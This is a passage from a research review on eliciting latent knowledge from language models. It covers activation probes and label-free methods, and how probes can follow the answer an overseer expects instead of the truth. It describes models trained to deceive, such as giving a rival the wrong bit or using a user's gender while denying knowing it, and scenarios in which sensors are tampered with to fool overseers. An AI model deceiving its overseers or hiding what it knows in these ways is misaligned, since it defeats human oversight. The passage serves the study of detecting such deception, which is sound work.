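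*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling training answers with the quality of the oversight behind them, then asking the model to answer as an ideal evaluator would. If no example comes from an ideal evaluator, the data again can't determine what the model should say.

### Finding the answer in the model's internal state

Researchers have also tried to recover the truth from a model's activations with probes, the simple classifiers that *Mirage Probes* used to look for ignored images. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of wrong labels by using none. Their method gives the model a question with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no". If p and q are the probe's probabilities that each version is true, training minimises

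(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was 4 percent more accurate on average than asking the model directly.

But a probe for what a person would say can satisfy the same formula, because people who would almost certainly accept "the diamond is there" would almost certainly reject "the diamond is not there". This was also a problem in practice. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2023 study by Farquhar and others found the method could detect whether a statement agreed with a character in the prompt instead of whether it was true.

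The most encouraging results come from models trained to make errors. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, a model whose prompt mentioned Bob accepted sums whose first digit was one too high.

The team trained probes on Alice's questions, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, and tested them on Bob's, where they differ. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a result near zero means the probe almost always scores the false statement higher.

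The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. In a harder test, the team trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best method reached 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe trained on Bob's errors and 0.87 for one trained on Alice's correct answers. The share of the gap recovered is

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

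or 75 percent before rounding. The method of Burns and colleagues recovered 54 percent in this test, and only 15 percent when the team trained it on all the questions, as its designers had intended.

Probes on the model's middle layers usually followed the correct answer, but those on later layers sometimes followed the answer the model was about to output. The test may also have been easier than the vault problem, because training taught the models both to answer correctly for Alice and to reproduce Bob's errors. Training only on labels from people who had been fooled would do less to reinforce an internal representation of the correct answer.

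*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can generalise when its training data don't separate the truth from the expected answer. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. For allies, the truth and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those cases could be tracking either.

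One model learned to give every rival the wrong bit. A probe trained only on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 for detecting the truth on rival cases. Since the expected answer for a rival is always the opposite of the truth, the same probe scored 0.994 for detecting the expected answer. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000, so the 0.006 does not show that the model no longer represented the truth.

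That second probe had about twice as many training examples. It may also have found only a copy of the input, because the prompt states the bit. More importantly, it needed correct labels for cases in which the model's answer is false, and people can't supply those labels in the vault.

In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on the same model and prompt, one trained on that prompt and one on a different version. Both classified every ally case correctly, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival cases. As with the two reporters, perfect performance where the labels are reliable did not predict performance elsewhere.

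### Other features that probes pick up

A probe can also track something unrelated to truth or the expected answer. Canavan and colleagues tested several methods on public statements that varied in both truth and political leaning. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about truth. None of the methods, including some trained on easy labelled questions, was reliable across all the tests, and combining methods helped only partly.

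They also tested training sets in which nearly all the examples were of one kind, such as a set of computer commands in which 99 percent were safe. Sensor data have the same imbalance, since accurate readings normally far outnumber false ones.

Methods without labels work best when the feature is already prominent in the model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), people were only 60 percent accurate at judging which of two blog posts a man wrote, and the paper's label-free method made better use of the model's ability than prompts containing people's labels did. When the task was to prefer poems containing the word "sun", a rule unconnected to what the model had learned about good poetry, the method did no better than guessing. Camera failure may be a prominent feature in a driving model, or it may be as obscure as the rule about "sun".

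It is also unclear how often probes are necessary. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent for true statements and 60 percent for false ones. It always answers "yes", but raising the threshold to 75 percent separates the true statements from the false ones without access to the model's activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that most of the knowledge probes seemed to uncover could be recovered from the output probabilities in this way. The rest improved the score by only 0.008 to 0.076, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

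In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Examining the models' internal states helped uncover the fact, but writing the start of a reply and letting the model continue it worked better.

All of these experiments used text, so they don't show how well a probe would detect a false camera or LiDAR reading. A direct test would be to train a probe on accurate readings and some kinds of false ones, then try it on a kind of false reading left out of training.

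Even a perfect probe can recover only what the model represents. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a predictor that forecasts the readings correctly without representing whether the scene is real or the sensors have been tampered with, so a probe could not recover which is the case. The model in a camera-only car could also lack this distinction when a spoofed image is identical to a real one.
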